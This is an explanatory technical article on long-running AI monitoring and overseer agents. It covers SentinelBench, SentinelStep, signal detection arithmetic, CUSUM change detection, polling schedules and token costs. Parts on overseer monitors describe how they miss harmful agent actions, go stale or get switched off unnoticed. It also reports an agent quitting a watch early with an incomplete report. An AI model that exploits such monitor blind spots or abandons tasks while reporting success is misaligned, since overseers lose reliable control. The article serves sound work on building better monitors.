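# Sustained Vigilance in Long-Running AI Monitors and Overseer Agents

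## What a monitoring agent does and how it can fail

A monitoring agent is an AI system that watches a source over time and responds when a specified event occurs. The source may be a web page, a computer system's log or the behaviour of another AI agent; a monitor that watches another agent is called an overseer agent. The event is usually rare, so the agent should do nothing for most of the watch. In contrast, developers have mostly built agents for tasks such as writing code or researching a question, where an agent makes progress by acting. People have done monitoring work for much longer than AI agents have, and psychologists have studied how well people do it since the 1940s.

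*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 100 test tasks for such agents. One task takes place on an imitation of a professional networking site. The user asks the agent to watch the jobs page, apply if a new role mentions Kubernetes (software for running programs across many machines) in its requirements, and report back. When the agent opens the page, a server begins to play back a script of events, in which a matching role appears at a time the designers picked at random from the first ten minutes. The agent has to find the listing, read the requirements, apply, and then end the run by opening a contact form that stands in for a message to the user. The server checks its own database for the application rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did.

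The instruction does not specify how often the agent should look, how long the wait will be, or whether such a job will appear. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never occurs, and the agent passes only if it reaches the end of the run without reporting one.

### The parts of a monitor

Most such agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the limited number of tokens it can take into account at once. The model produces only text, so when it writes a request to click a button or read a file (a tool call), the software around it, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. In the agent that Maldaner and colleagues tested, the model receives a screenshot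 at each turn and picks a tool such as click, type or scroll. The loop runs until the model stops making tool calls or uses the tool that ends the run.

Every monitor has a source to watch, a way of checking it, some memory between checks, a decision about whether the event has occurred, and a response. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, a mechanism that Microsoft built into its research prototype Magentic-UI. SentinelStep reduces most of these parts to one rule: perform certain actions at every interval until a condition holds. The user can see and change the interval, actions, and condition before monitoring begins.

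If the harness keeps every reading, the context window fills. An agent that reads a 5,000-token page once a minute would fill a window of 128,000 tokens in about 25 minutes and one of a million tokens in three hours and twenty minutes. The useful limit may come sooner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model can retrieve one fact from 128,000 tokens and still fail at much shorter lengths when it has to relate several facts to each other. SentinelStep avoids filling the window by saving the agent's state after the first check and returning to that state for each later one. The agent keeps what it knew at the start, but it may have no record of what it saw or did in the checks since then unless the source itself shows it.

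Discarding context can also do harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on chains of 2 to 32 steps, each building on the ones before. As the chains got longer, success fell more steeply when the harness compressed the context than when it left the context alone. A check on a Kubernetes job hardly depends on the previous check, so clearing the context probably does a monitor less harm, at least when it can check the condition without any history.

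The agent may only need to compare two numbers to make its decision, or it may need to interpret text. While validating their tasks, Maldaner and colleagues had to repair one in which the user wanted to hear of any messages about failures in a payment system. The script also contained messages about errors on the checkout page, which a sensible reader might or might not have counted. The response varies too. In 38 of the tasks the agent only has to notice the information and tell the user, while in another 42 it must also take some action to uncover the information or respond to it. An unnecessary message takes a moment of the user's time, but a job application or a share purchase is harder to undo.

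Several companies now offer monitoring to the public. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's monitoring tasks run at most once an hour on paid plans, and other tasks start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave its programming agent, Claude Code, a Monitor tool that can follow a training run or a software test while the agent does other work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes an agent that works while the user's laptop is closed and can, for instance, copy each new booking confirmation from email into a spreadsheet.

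### Web pages, logs and other agents

Web pages are designed for people to browse, and the information a monitor needs is often a click or two away. For example, a chat sidebar does not show attachments, and a list of jobs may not show their requirements. Some pages don't update until the browser reloads them. Checking a page can also change what the agent is monitoring. In one SentinelBench task, the agent must send an alert when unread messages appear in three more chats, but it must not open any of them, because the senders would see that their messages had been read.

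A log is the record that a program writes of its own operation as it runs. The main difficulty in monitoring logs is their volume. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) notes that a single service can produce tens of gigabytes of logs a day, and at roughly four characters per token, even ten gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens. Operators also often cannot say in advance what the event they are looking for will look like. *LLM4Log* (2026) defines log anomaly detection as the search for unexpected or undesired patterns of system behaviour. The usual procedure is to split the log into sessions or windows, convert each into a form that a model can process, and compute a score or label for it. Software updates change the log's format, and with it what counts as normal.

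An overseer agent watches a source that takes actions, each of which may be harmless on its own. The monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reread the conversation at every turn, use a safety classifier to estimate the probability that it is safe so far, and raise an alarm based on that estimate, while keeping false alarms to a set rate. How much harm they caught depended strongly on whether the classifier had learned to judge unfinished text. Some monitors keep a running average in which old evidence fades at a fixed rate per minute. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) argues that these monitors are at risk of failing when an agent acts faster or slower than the pace they were tuned for.

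Reports from agents also go out of date. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a main agent that has handed parts of a software repair to several subagents. One subagent reports that its tests pass. Another then changes the code so that the report no longer holds, but no message flags this. An overseer that reads the reports one at a time will find nothing wrong.

### What the monitor is waiting for

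A monitor that checks infrequently will detect lasting events late and can miss brief ones entirely. An email stays in the inbox after it arrives, so a monitor that looks an hour later will still find it. But if a share price dips below $500 and recovers between two checks, the page may not show that it happened. Most SentinelBench tasks involve lasting events, and Maldaner and colleagues leave brief ones to future work, so a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that an agent could catch a dip in a price.

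The wording of the condition also affects what the agent has to remember. "Tell me when the post reaches 100 likes" is an absolute condition, which the agent can check from the current page alone. "Tell me when it gets 100 more likes" is relative, so the agent also has to remember how many likes the post had at the start. If the harness has trimmed that first reading from the context, the agent can't tell whether the condition is met, however often it checks the page. Saving the starting state, as SentinelStep does, solves this problem if the first check recorded the right number.

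### How a watch fails

A miss is a target event that the monitor did not report. Either the monitor did not check while the event was visible, or it checked and did not recognise the event. For example, an agent looking for jobs that mention Kubernetes may read only the title of a new listing and miss the word in the description. More frequent checks help catch brief events, but they do not help an agent that reads only titles.

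A false alarm is a report of a target event that did not occur. Language models are prone to false alarms when they read logs without outside knowledge of the system. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) found that models without this knowledge caught most of the true anomalies but also flagged many normal events, and that adding it to the prompt improved the results substantially.

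How much a false alarm rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of checks or records in which the event is present. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses two public log collections, in which 2.93% of sessions and 7.41% of messages are anomalous. Many monitoring tasks have far lower base rates. An agent that checks a jobs page every minute for a week makes 10,080 checks. If one suitable role appears and the agent responds at once, the event is present in only one of them.

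The base rate also affects how to read a monitor's results. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports on a simple monitor that replays the steps of other agents and tries to flag runs that will fail. On one dataset, 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but this was only 1.02 times the share of all runs that failed. On another, it caught every failure, but 16% of its alarms were correct, no better than flagging every run. At a much stricter setting, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures.

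An early stop occurs when an agent quits watching before the event happens, whether or not it claims that the event happened. An agent that raises a false alarm about the Kubernetes job and then quits has made both errors. Some agents instead quit and report that they found nothing. In one SentinelBench run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stopped watching and reported that it "did not find any conversation where Diana Miller @mentioned you". This was true, but the user had asked to be told when she did, so the agent should have kept waiting.

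A monitor can also recognise the event but respond too late. SentinelBench accepts any correct response before the end of the run and measures the delay separately. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a study of sensing systems that detect movements, is stricter. It gives each event a start, an end and a deadline, and counts the event as missed if the alarm comes after the deadline or after the event ends. Such an alarm does not always count as a false alarm, because a short grace period follows each event. The right rule depends on the use. An hour's delay hardly matters for a job that stays open for a month, but it makes an alert about a brief price dip worthless.

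The last failure, in which the monitor has been switched off without anyone noticing, is the hardest to see. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's tasks may pause when they are inactive, when an action needs approval, or when the user archives the associated chat. Anthropic says that every watch in Claude Code ends after five minutes by default and after thirty at most. The agent receives one notice and can start the watch again. If it doesn't, the user hears nothing, just as when the watch was running and had nothing to report. A benchmark can also miss this failure, since an agent that stopped monitoring would still pass all 20 of the SentinelBench tasks in which nothing happens.

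### Why most benchmarks do not test waiting

Few tests of AI agents could reveal any of these failures. In most of them, "environments only change when the agents act", as Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gaia2*. The agent may have to book a trip on a copy of a travel site or repair a program, and neither the site nor the program changes while it thinks, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The agent therefore can't miss an event between checks, and it isn't penalized for always acting instead of waiting.

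One practical reason for this design is that real events do not repeat. Microsoft Research gives the example of waiting for a software project to collect 10,000 stars, which are bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. This happens only once, so a second agent cannot monitor the same event under the same conditions. A fair comparison needs a simulated environment with its own clock and a script that the experimenter can replay.

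A few recent benchmarks have environments that change while the agent works. Gaia2 simulates a smartphone in 1,120 scenarios, where the clock runs and messages arrive while the model thinks. But the harness adds notices of important events to the model's context before each step, so the agent often does not have to check for them. The environments of *AdaExploreBench* (2026) change their rules without notice, and the agent must detect the change itself. Async-RBench delivers results from subagents while the main agent is busy. Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100 for handling these results, and in some runs the main agent finished before integrating results it needed.

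SentinelBench comes closest to testing the act of watching, because its agents must look at ordinary web pages and judge when to stop. Its runs last ten minutes by default, and the longest run that Maldaner and colleagues report lasted about forty minutes.

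## Misses, false alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

A ten-minute benchmark run gives a monitor few chances to raise a false alarm. Over a day or a week the chances add up, and a monitor that raises a false alarm on one check in a thousand can send more false reports than true ones. Psychologists, engineers and statisticians worked out this arithmetic decades before anyone used language models as monitors.

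### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory treats each check as a decision based on uncertain evidence. The evidence tends to be stronger when the event has occurred than when it has not, but the two ranges overlap. To a monitor watching for Kubernetes job listings, a listing about "container orchestration" may look like a better match than one that mentions Kubernetes once, near the end. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds its criterion. Its hit rate, H, is the share of checks with the event present that lead to an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of event-free checks that do. Lowering the criterion raises both rates.

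Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that separate how well a monitor can tell events from non-events (its sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence it requires (its criterion, c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d′ of 0 means the monitor can't tell events from non-events at all. A positive c means it is biased against raising an alarm, and a negative c means it is biased toward raising one.

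Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who take a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but claims to recognise half of the new ones. The first person gives more correct answers, 84% compared with 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0, and the second person just says "yes" more readily. The percentage of correct answers is even less informative for rare events. If the event is present on one check in 1,440, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

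The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the event has occurred. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether this is true. The formulas also fail when a monitor makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to count half an error instead of none. With this fix, a monitor that catches 95% of events and raises no false alarms gets a d′ of 4.5 if the test has 200 event-free checks and 5.1 if it has 2,000. The difference reflects the length of the test, so a very high d′ from a short test does not mean much.

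### How much evidence to require

The best criterion depends on how rare the event is and how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the base rate per check. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the monitor's evidence is when the event is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the event is present, given that evidence, are the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p).

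An alarm is worthwhile when the probability that the event is present, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is absent, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If the event is present on one check in 1,440 and the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 1,439, meaning the evidence has to be 1,439 times as probable with the event as without it. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 14. "Tell me if the payment system fails" and "buy the shares if the price falls" may therefore need very different criteria, even if the two events are equally rare and easy to recognise.

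### One check a minute for a day

A monitor that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will raise about 1.4 false alarms a day on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.999^1,440, or about 76%.

Now suppose that one real event occurs each day and is visible on a single check, and that the monitor's hit rate is 95%. On an average day the monitor raises 0.95 true alarms and 1.44 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are true, is about 40%. If the event came once a week, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each true one, and its precision would be 9%.

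To reach 90% precision with one event a day, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate near 0.007%, or about one false alarm every nine or ten days. A stricter criterion could achieve this, but the monitor would miss more events. A hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% correspond to a d′ of 4.7. At that d′, a criterion strict enough for 90% precision lowers the hit rate to about 82%. Keeping the hit rate at 95% would require a d′ of 5.4, so the monitor would have to get better at reading the page.

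But high precision isn't always the right aim. The table applies the threshold formula to a monitor with a d′ of 4.7 and one event a day.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best hit rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 0.07 | 92% |
| 10 times | 91% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 100 times | 96% | 2.4 | 28% |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 10 | 9% |

The original monitor, with its precision of 40%, has the right criterion if a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. That criterion may be reasonable for detecting a payment system failure, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that applies for a job or buys shares whenever it raises an alarm.

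Checking less often also reduces false alarms, but this only works for lasting events. With the same error rates and one check an hour, the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 43 days, and its precision would be about 98%.

### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem early because they were looking for a few attacks in very large logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small network with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

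Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be true. If it caught 70% of intrusions, the figure would fall only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. At one false alarm per thousand harmless records, about 2% of alarms would be true even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that such systems are limited mainly by how well they can suppress false alarms.

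Axelsson then compares this standard with published tests of real detectors, using the most favourable figure wherever a test gave a range. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The worst included every system that looked for unusual behaviour rather than signs of known attacks. A few came close to the standard, including the best one in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. These comparisons are rough because Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions per day rather than measuring it. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

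Because intrusions are so rare, a record that raises no alarm almost certainly contains no intrusion, but this would be true with nearly any detector, including one that was switched off.

### When errors repeat

The 76% chance of a false alarm in a day holds only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely for a monitor that checks the same page repeatedly. Suppose the page changes once an hour, so the monitor sees each version 60 times, and it always gives the same answer about the same version. If it misreads one version in a thousand, its false-alarm rate per check is still 0.1%, and it still averages 1.4 false alarms a day. But the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls from 76% to 2.4%, because the false alarms come in runs of 60.

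If the harness passes every repeated alarm on to the user, precision stays at 40% on average. If it combines each run of identical alarms into one report, precision rises to about 98%, and the user gets a false report about once every six weeks.

Repeated errors do more harm when they are misses. Suppose a job listing stays up for ten checks and the monitor has a 95% chance of recognising it each time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses the listing all ten times is about one in ten trillion. If a monitor that misses the listing on the first check always misses it again, the chance is 5%. An agent that reads only the titles of listings is close to the second case.

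A second look helps when it differs from the first. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists in the 1940s found they often disagreed about the same X-ray, partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion. A monitoring agent could do something similar by scanning the titles on every check and opening any listing that might match. The second step would catch some of the false alarms from the first because the agent would be reading text it had not yet seen, but it would not recover any listing the agent had already dismissed.

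Repeated errors also make monitors harder to test. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent checks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.007%, a tester would need about 41,000 independent checks without a false alarm, which would take four weeks at one a minute. If the monitor always gives the same answer about the same page, the tester would need 41,000 different pages.

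Current benchmarks are much smaller than this. An agent that checked once a minute would make only 200 checks across the 20 SentinelBench tasks without an event. Even if it passed all 20 and its errors were independent, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%, or more than 20 false alarms a day.

### Adding up evidence over time

Some events are hard to recognise from any single check. A server may slow down slightly, or an agent may take a series of actions that are each only a little suspicious. Acting on every weak signal would cause many false alarms, but ignoring them all would mean missing these events. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for intrusion detectors and proposes policies that wait before responding to a signal. Statisticians have studied a more general version of the problem, called quickest change detection. The behaviour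 of the monitored source changes at an unknown moment, and the monitor has to notice the change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

The simplest way to detect a change, the Shewhart chart, compares each new reading with a fixed limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that this method gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. However, it can be slow to catch a small change because it ignores earlier readings. A monitor that answers "yes" or "no" afresh on each check works the same way.

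In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that keeps a running total instead, in a paper called *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. It is known as the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM. After check n, the total is

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ℓ(n)),

where ℓ(n) is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the latest reading. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, h. Readings that favour the event raise the total and other readings lower it, but never below zero. A long quiet period therefore does not build up a deficit that a later event would have to overcome.

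For example, suppose a server's rescaled response time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading x is then x − 0.5. Starting from zero, readings of 0.2, 1.5, 1.1 and −0.4 would bring the total to 0, 1.0, 1.6 and 0.7. Each reading lowers the total by 0.5 on average before the fault, except that the total can't fall below zero, and raises it by 0.5 on average afterward. This average gain after the fault is the information per check, measured in nats.

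The level h determines both the false alarm rate and the detection delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the standard bound that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h checks. Xie and colleagues explain that the average delay after a real change is about h divided by the information per check. With h at 9.2, false alarms come at most about once in 10,000 checks on average, or roughly once a week for a monitor that checks every minute. If each check provides 0.5 nats of information, the delay is about 18 checks, or 18 minutes.

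A monitor that judged each reading separately would do much worse on the same server. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 checks, it would have to set its alarm threshold so high that only 0.3% of readings after the fault would exceed it, so it would need about 300 checks on average to notice the fault.

Extra protection against false alarms also adds fairly little delay under CUSUM, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 checks to the delay in this example. But even if false alarms average one a week, the first can come much sooner. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the alarm level is high. With an average of 10,000 checks between false alarms, the chance of one on the first day is therefore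 about 13%.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule gives the shortest delay for every possible time of the change. Lorden instead compared rules by their worst-case delay. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), he proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. According to Xie and colleagues, later researchers proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate.

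CUSUM is most useful when each check provides little information and the event lasts. A monitor with a d′ of 4.7 gets about 11 nats from each check under the same normal model, so it usually has enough evidence after one check and gains little from keeping a running total. If a share price dips for five minutes, it will have recovered long before a rule with an 18-minute delay raises an alarm.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

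The simple formulas for CUSUM assume that the developer knows how readings are distributed before and after the event, that the readings are independent, and that the change persists. Server response times may come close to meeting these conditions, but a language model's answers to "Has the event occurred?" usually don't. The formula for the delay is an approximation that works best when h is large.

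A bare "yes" does not show how strong the evidence was, but the developer can still use CUSUM if the hit rate and false-alarm rate are known. With rates of 95% and 0.1%, each "yes" adds 6.9 to the total and each "no" subtracts 3.0. If the alarm level is 9.2, one "yes" does not trigger the alarm, but a second on either of the next two checks does. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms from 1.4 a day to about one a year.

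In practice, the second "yes" may add almost no information. A language model that has misread a page will probably misread it again a minute later if the page and the prompt are the same. SentinelStep, which returns the agent to the same saved state before each check, may make such repeated errors more likely. Requiring two positive answers would then produce nearly as many false alarms as requiring one, and would delay reports of real events.

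The developer can learn more from each check by asking for a rating instead, for example from 1 ("definitely absent") to 6 ("definitely present"). As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, six ratings give five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, one for each place the criterion could go. The developer can use these pairs to choose a criterion and check whether the evidence has the same spread with and without the event. But the ratings are not likelihood ratios. A model that reports 90% confidence may be right much more or less often than that, and the same reported confidence may mean different things on different pages.

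If the scores aren't calibrated to the true probabilities, setting h to 9.2 no longer guarantees an average of 10,000 checks between false alarms. The developer has to find the right value of h by running the monitor on data without events, which takes a long time when false alarms are meant to be rare. At one false alarm in 10,000 checks, a monitor that checks once a minute would produce only about four in a month.

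*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how far a real detector can fall short of the theory. The detector reads a language model's output token by token and tries to raise an alarm as soon as the model starts to make things up. It is a small neural network that scores each token on 33 features, such as the probability the model gave it, so the study does not test a language model's own yes-or-no answers. But the detector does work on text, and its scores are strongly correlated from one token to the next.

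Itkin estimates that the best possible detector with one false alarm per 100 tokens would have an average delay of 1.3 tokens. The network caught only 24% to 30% of cases, depending on how its scores were used, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the text, the detectors in the study had an average delay of 56 to 66 tokens.

The simple formula for the delay predicted these results poorly. The features contained an estimated 3.5 nats of information per token, but the network's score captured only 0.78. At 0.78 nats per token, the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the network's actual delay on the cases it caught. The standard correction for correlated scores predicts 126 tokens, about ten times too long. A developer would therefore have needed to measure the delay rather than rely on either formula.

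Better calibration would not have closed the gap. Rescaling the network's scores does not change how much information they carry, and a more flexible adjustment increased that information by only 12%. Calibration helps a developer choose the alarm level, but it does not make the monitor much better at telling events from non-events.

Itkin also measured how much the detector gained from adding up evidence across tokens. A simple linear model that scored each token separately took 31 tokens to raise an alarm on the cases it caught. A more flexible model that also scored tokens separately took 18, and adding CUSUM to it reduced this to 13. Better scoring of individual tokens therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement. The results come from a single dataset, but they suggest that a developer with a slow or unreliable monitor should first improve the information the monitor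 gets from each check.

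## Deciding when to look: polling, scheduled checks and event triggers

A monitor can only report what is on a page when it looks, however well it reads. The simplest design is polling, in which the monitor checks at intervals even if nothing has changed. In event-driven monitoring, the monitor stays idle until the source, or a cheap program that watches the source, wakes it. Polling costs money for as long as it runs, while event-driven monitoring depends on a signal that may not arrive. Many working systems combine the two.

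### Polling at a fixed interval

If a monitor checks every Δ minutes and an event is equally likely to occur at any moment, the event falls on average halfway between two checks. The mean delay is therefore Δ/2 plus the time the monitor needs to process what it sees. Over T minutes, the monitor makes about T/Δ checks. Before processing, hourly polling has a mean delay of 30 minutes and takes 24 checks a day, while polling every minute reduces the delay to 30 seconds but takes 1,440 checks.

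If the event is visible for only d minutes, and d is shorter than the interval Δ between checks, the probability that a check happens while it is visible is d/Δ. The monitor therefore misses the event with probability 1 − d/Δ, even if it recognises everything it sees. An hourly check, the most frequent that ChatGPT offers, would miss a five-minute dip in a share price 92% of the time.

These formulas assume that the timing of events is independent of the timing of checks. If a backup slows a server for two minutes at the start of every hour, a monitor that checks at half past will always miss it. Randomly varying the time of each check would solve this. Claude Code shifts its scheduled checks so that many sessions don't call Anthropic's servers at the same moment, but this doesn't help here because the shift is constant. According to Anthropic, a task with evenly spaced runs starts late by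 the same amount every time, up to half the interval and capped at 30 minutes. This doesn't change the average time to detect an event that occurs at random, but a daily check set for 9:00, when a company publishes its results, may not run until 9:30.

The developer can choose the interval by balancing the cost of checking against the cost of delay. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of events per minute, and w the cost of each minute of delay. Checking then costs c/Δ per minute, and delay costs λwΔ/2 per minute on average. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which happens at

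Δ = √(2c/(λw)).

For example, suppose a check costs $0.02, one event occurs each day, and each minute of delay costs $0.10. The total cost is lowest when the monitor checks every 24 minutes. The 60 checks cost $1.20 a day, and the average delay of 12 minutes costs another $1.20. Checking every minute would cost $28.85 a day in total, and checking every hour would cost $3.48. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since halving or doubling it raises the daily total only from $2.40 to $3.00.

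False alarms make each check more expensive. If one check in a thousand raises a false alarm that costs the user $10, each check costs an average of $0.03, and the best interval rises to 29 minutes.

The formula only works for events that last until the monitor finds them. A monitor that checks every 24 minutes would miss 79% of five-minute price dips. To be sure of looking during each dip, it would have to check every five minutes, which would cost $5.76 a day.

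### Changing the interval during the watch

Many events are more likely at some times than at others. The formula still gives a reasonable interval if λ is the current rate. Because of the square root, the monitor should check twice as often when the event is four times as likely.

Some monitors adjust their interval less formally. SentinelStep first guesses an interval based on the task, using different intervals for an email inbox and a company's quarterly earnings, and then adjusts it based on what happens. In Claude Code, a user can ask for repeated checks without giving an interval. According to Anthropic, Claude then chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each check, with short waits while a build (the process that turns source code into a program) is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending.

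Another common rule is backoff, which lengthens the interval each time a check finds nothing new. This makes sense when a long silence suggests that the source has become inactive. But if the event is equally likely at every moment, a long silence doesn't mean it will come later, and backoff delays the response for no reason. A monitor that starts with a one-minute interval and doubles it each time will check after 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and so on. If the event occurs after 260 minutes, the monitor will find it at 511 minutes, more than four hours late. A maximum interval, such as Claude Code's one hour, limits this delay.

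In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules with a learned schedule. In their simulated weeks, an agent had many instructions to carry out when certain conditions held, and had to look up the conditions in sources such as a clock or a package tracker. The instructions shared a budget of 10 or 21 checks for the week. The learned schedule scored each possible check using information such as the time, the instruction's urgency and the remaining budget. Di and colleagues trained it on the best schedules for past weeks, which they computed with hindsight.

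Fixed-interval polling needed 3.5 to 4.7 times as many checks as the learned schedule to match its results. A rule that concentrated checks in known time windows needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many. Adding backoff to that rule made no difference with the smaller budget and made it less efficient with the larger one.

Planning ahead helped only when checks were scarce. With 31 or more checks a week, the learned schedule did no better than a policy that considered only how useful each check would be at the time. The training and test weeks came from the same generator, so the learned schedule may do worse on a real source with different patterns. A user waiting for a single job listing usually has no such patterns to learn from, so a fixed interval is hard to improve on.

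### Why keeping the history is expensive

The formula for the best interval assumes that every check costs the same. This is not true if the harness keeps all earlier readings in the context window. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it the whole history each time. If each reading adds s tokens, the model reads s tokens at the first check, 2s at the second and ns at the nth, for a total of

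s × n(n + 1)/2.

A monitor that reads a 2,000-token page every minute for four hours, with all earlier readings kept in its context, makes 240 checks and processes about 58 million input tokens. If the harness removes the earlier readings before each check, the total falls to 0.48 million. At $3 per million input tokens, Anthropic's listed price for its older model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watch costs $174 with the history and $1.44 without it. Doubling the watch to eight hours would roughly quadruple the first figure but only double the second.

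Prompt caching makes the history cheaper to keep. The provider stores its processing of text the model has already read, and charges less if the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text and 1.25 times the normal price for text it adds to the cache. If the cache always worked, the 240 checks would cost about $19. This is still 13 times what they would cost with the history cleared, and it grows with the square of the number of checks.

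The cache also expires after five minutes by default. Google Cloud, which sells access to Anthropic's models, notes that each use renews the cache. A monitor that checks every six minutes would therefore never benefit from it. Its 240 checks a day would cost $217, more than without caching, because each check would add the whole history to the cache again.

As a result, checking more often can be cheaper. If the monitor keeps its history for a day, checking every 4 minutes and 45 seconds costs about $30, while checking every ten minutes without a cache costs about $63. Claude Code uses the shorter interval for tasks set to run every five minutes. Anthropic says each run starts 15 seconds early because the cache would otherwise have expired. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, developers can instead pay twice the normal input price to store text for an hour.

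Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, measured the growth in token use in a simulation. A small language model waited for a remote job to finish and then had to report a code the job had produced. When the model polled, it checked the job every 15 simulated minutes. The table shows the average number of tokens each design used.

| Design | 1-hour wait | 12-hour wait | 24-hour wait |
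|---|---|---|---|
| Polling with the full history | 925 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Polling with only the current status | 626 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Script that calls the agent once, when the job ends | 204 | 205 | 212 |

When the wait doubled from 12 to 24 hours, token use rose 3.7-fold with the full history and twofold without it. The script used almost the same number of tokens however long the job took, because the model did nothing during the wait.

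Hunt and colleagues also tried having the agent wait inside a single tool call. This worked for a ten-minute job but failed for every job of an hour or more, because they assumed the harness would end any call after an hour. Real limits can be shorter. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a command in Claude Code can run for at most ten minutes unless the user changes the settings. When commands reach their time limit, the harness moves most of them to the background but stops any that begin with an instruction to sleep.

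SentinelStep keeps the resources used by each check roughly constant by returning the agent to its saved starting state. After each check, a coordinating program called the orchestrator determines whether the condition holds and, if not, schedules the next one.

After a reset, the agent cannot tell that a price has fallen three days in a row unless the page shows the earlier prices. The harness could have the agent write a short note after each check and include the note in the saved state. But in another simulation, Hunt and colleagues found that a note can replace the history only if it lists the facts the agent will need later.

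### Calling the model only when the page changes

Even with a reset, a polling monitor pays the model to read pages that have not changed. The wait_for tool, which Maldaner and colleagues built for their SentinelBench tests, avoids most of this cost. The agent gives the tool a condition in plain language and a time limit, such as "a new email to arrive" and 300 seconds. The tool then works as follows:

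1. It saves the text of the page as a baseline.
2. Every second, it reads the text again and compares it with the baseline line by line to find the blocks that have changed.
3. It discards any block that the model has already judged.
4. If new blocks remain, it asks the model whether they satisfy the condition. A "yes" ends the wait. After a "no", the tool waits at least 20 seconds before it asks again, then 40 seconds, and then 60 seconds each time.
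5. It reloads the page after three minutes, again six minutes later, and then every eight minutes, because some pages do not update by themselves.
6. When the time runs out, it reloads the page once more and shows the model every difference from the baseline, including those the model has already judged.

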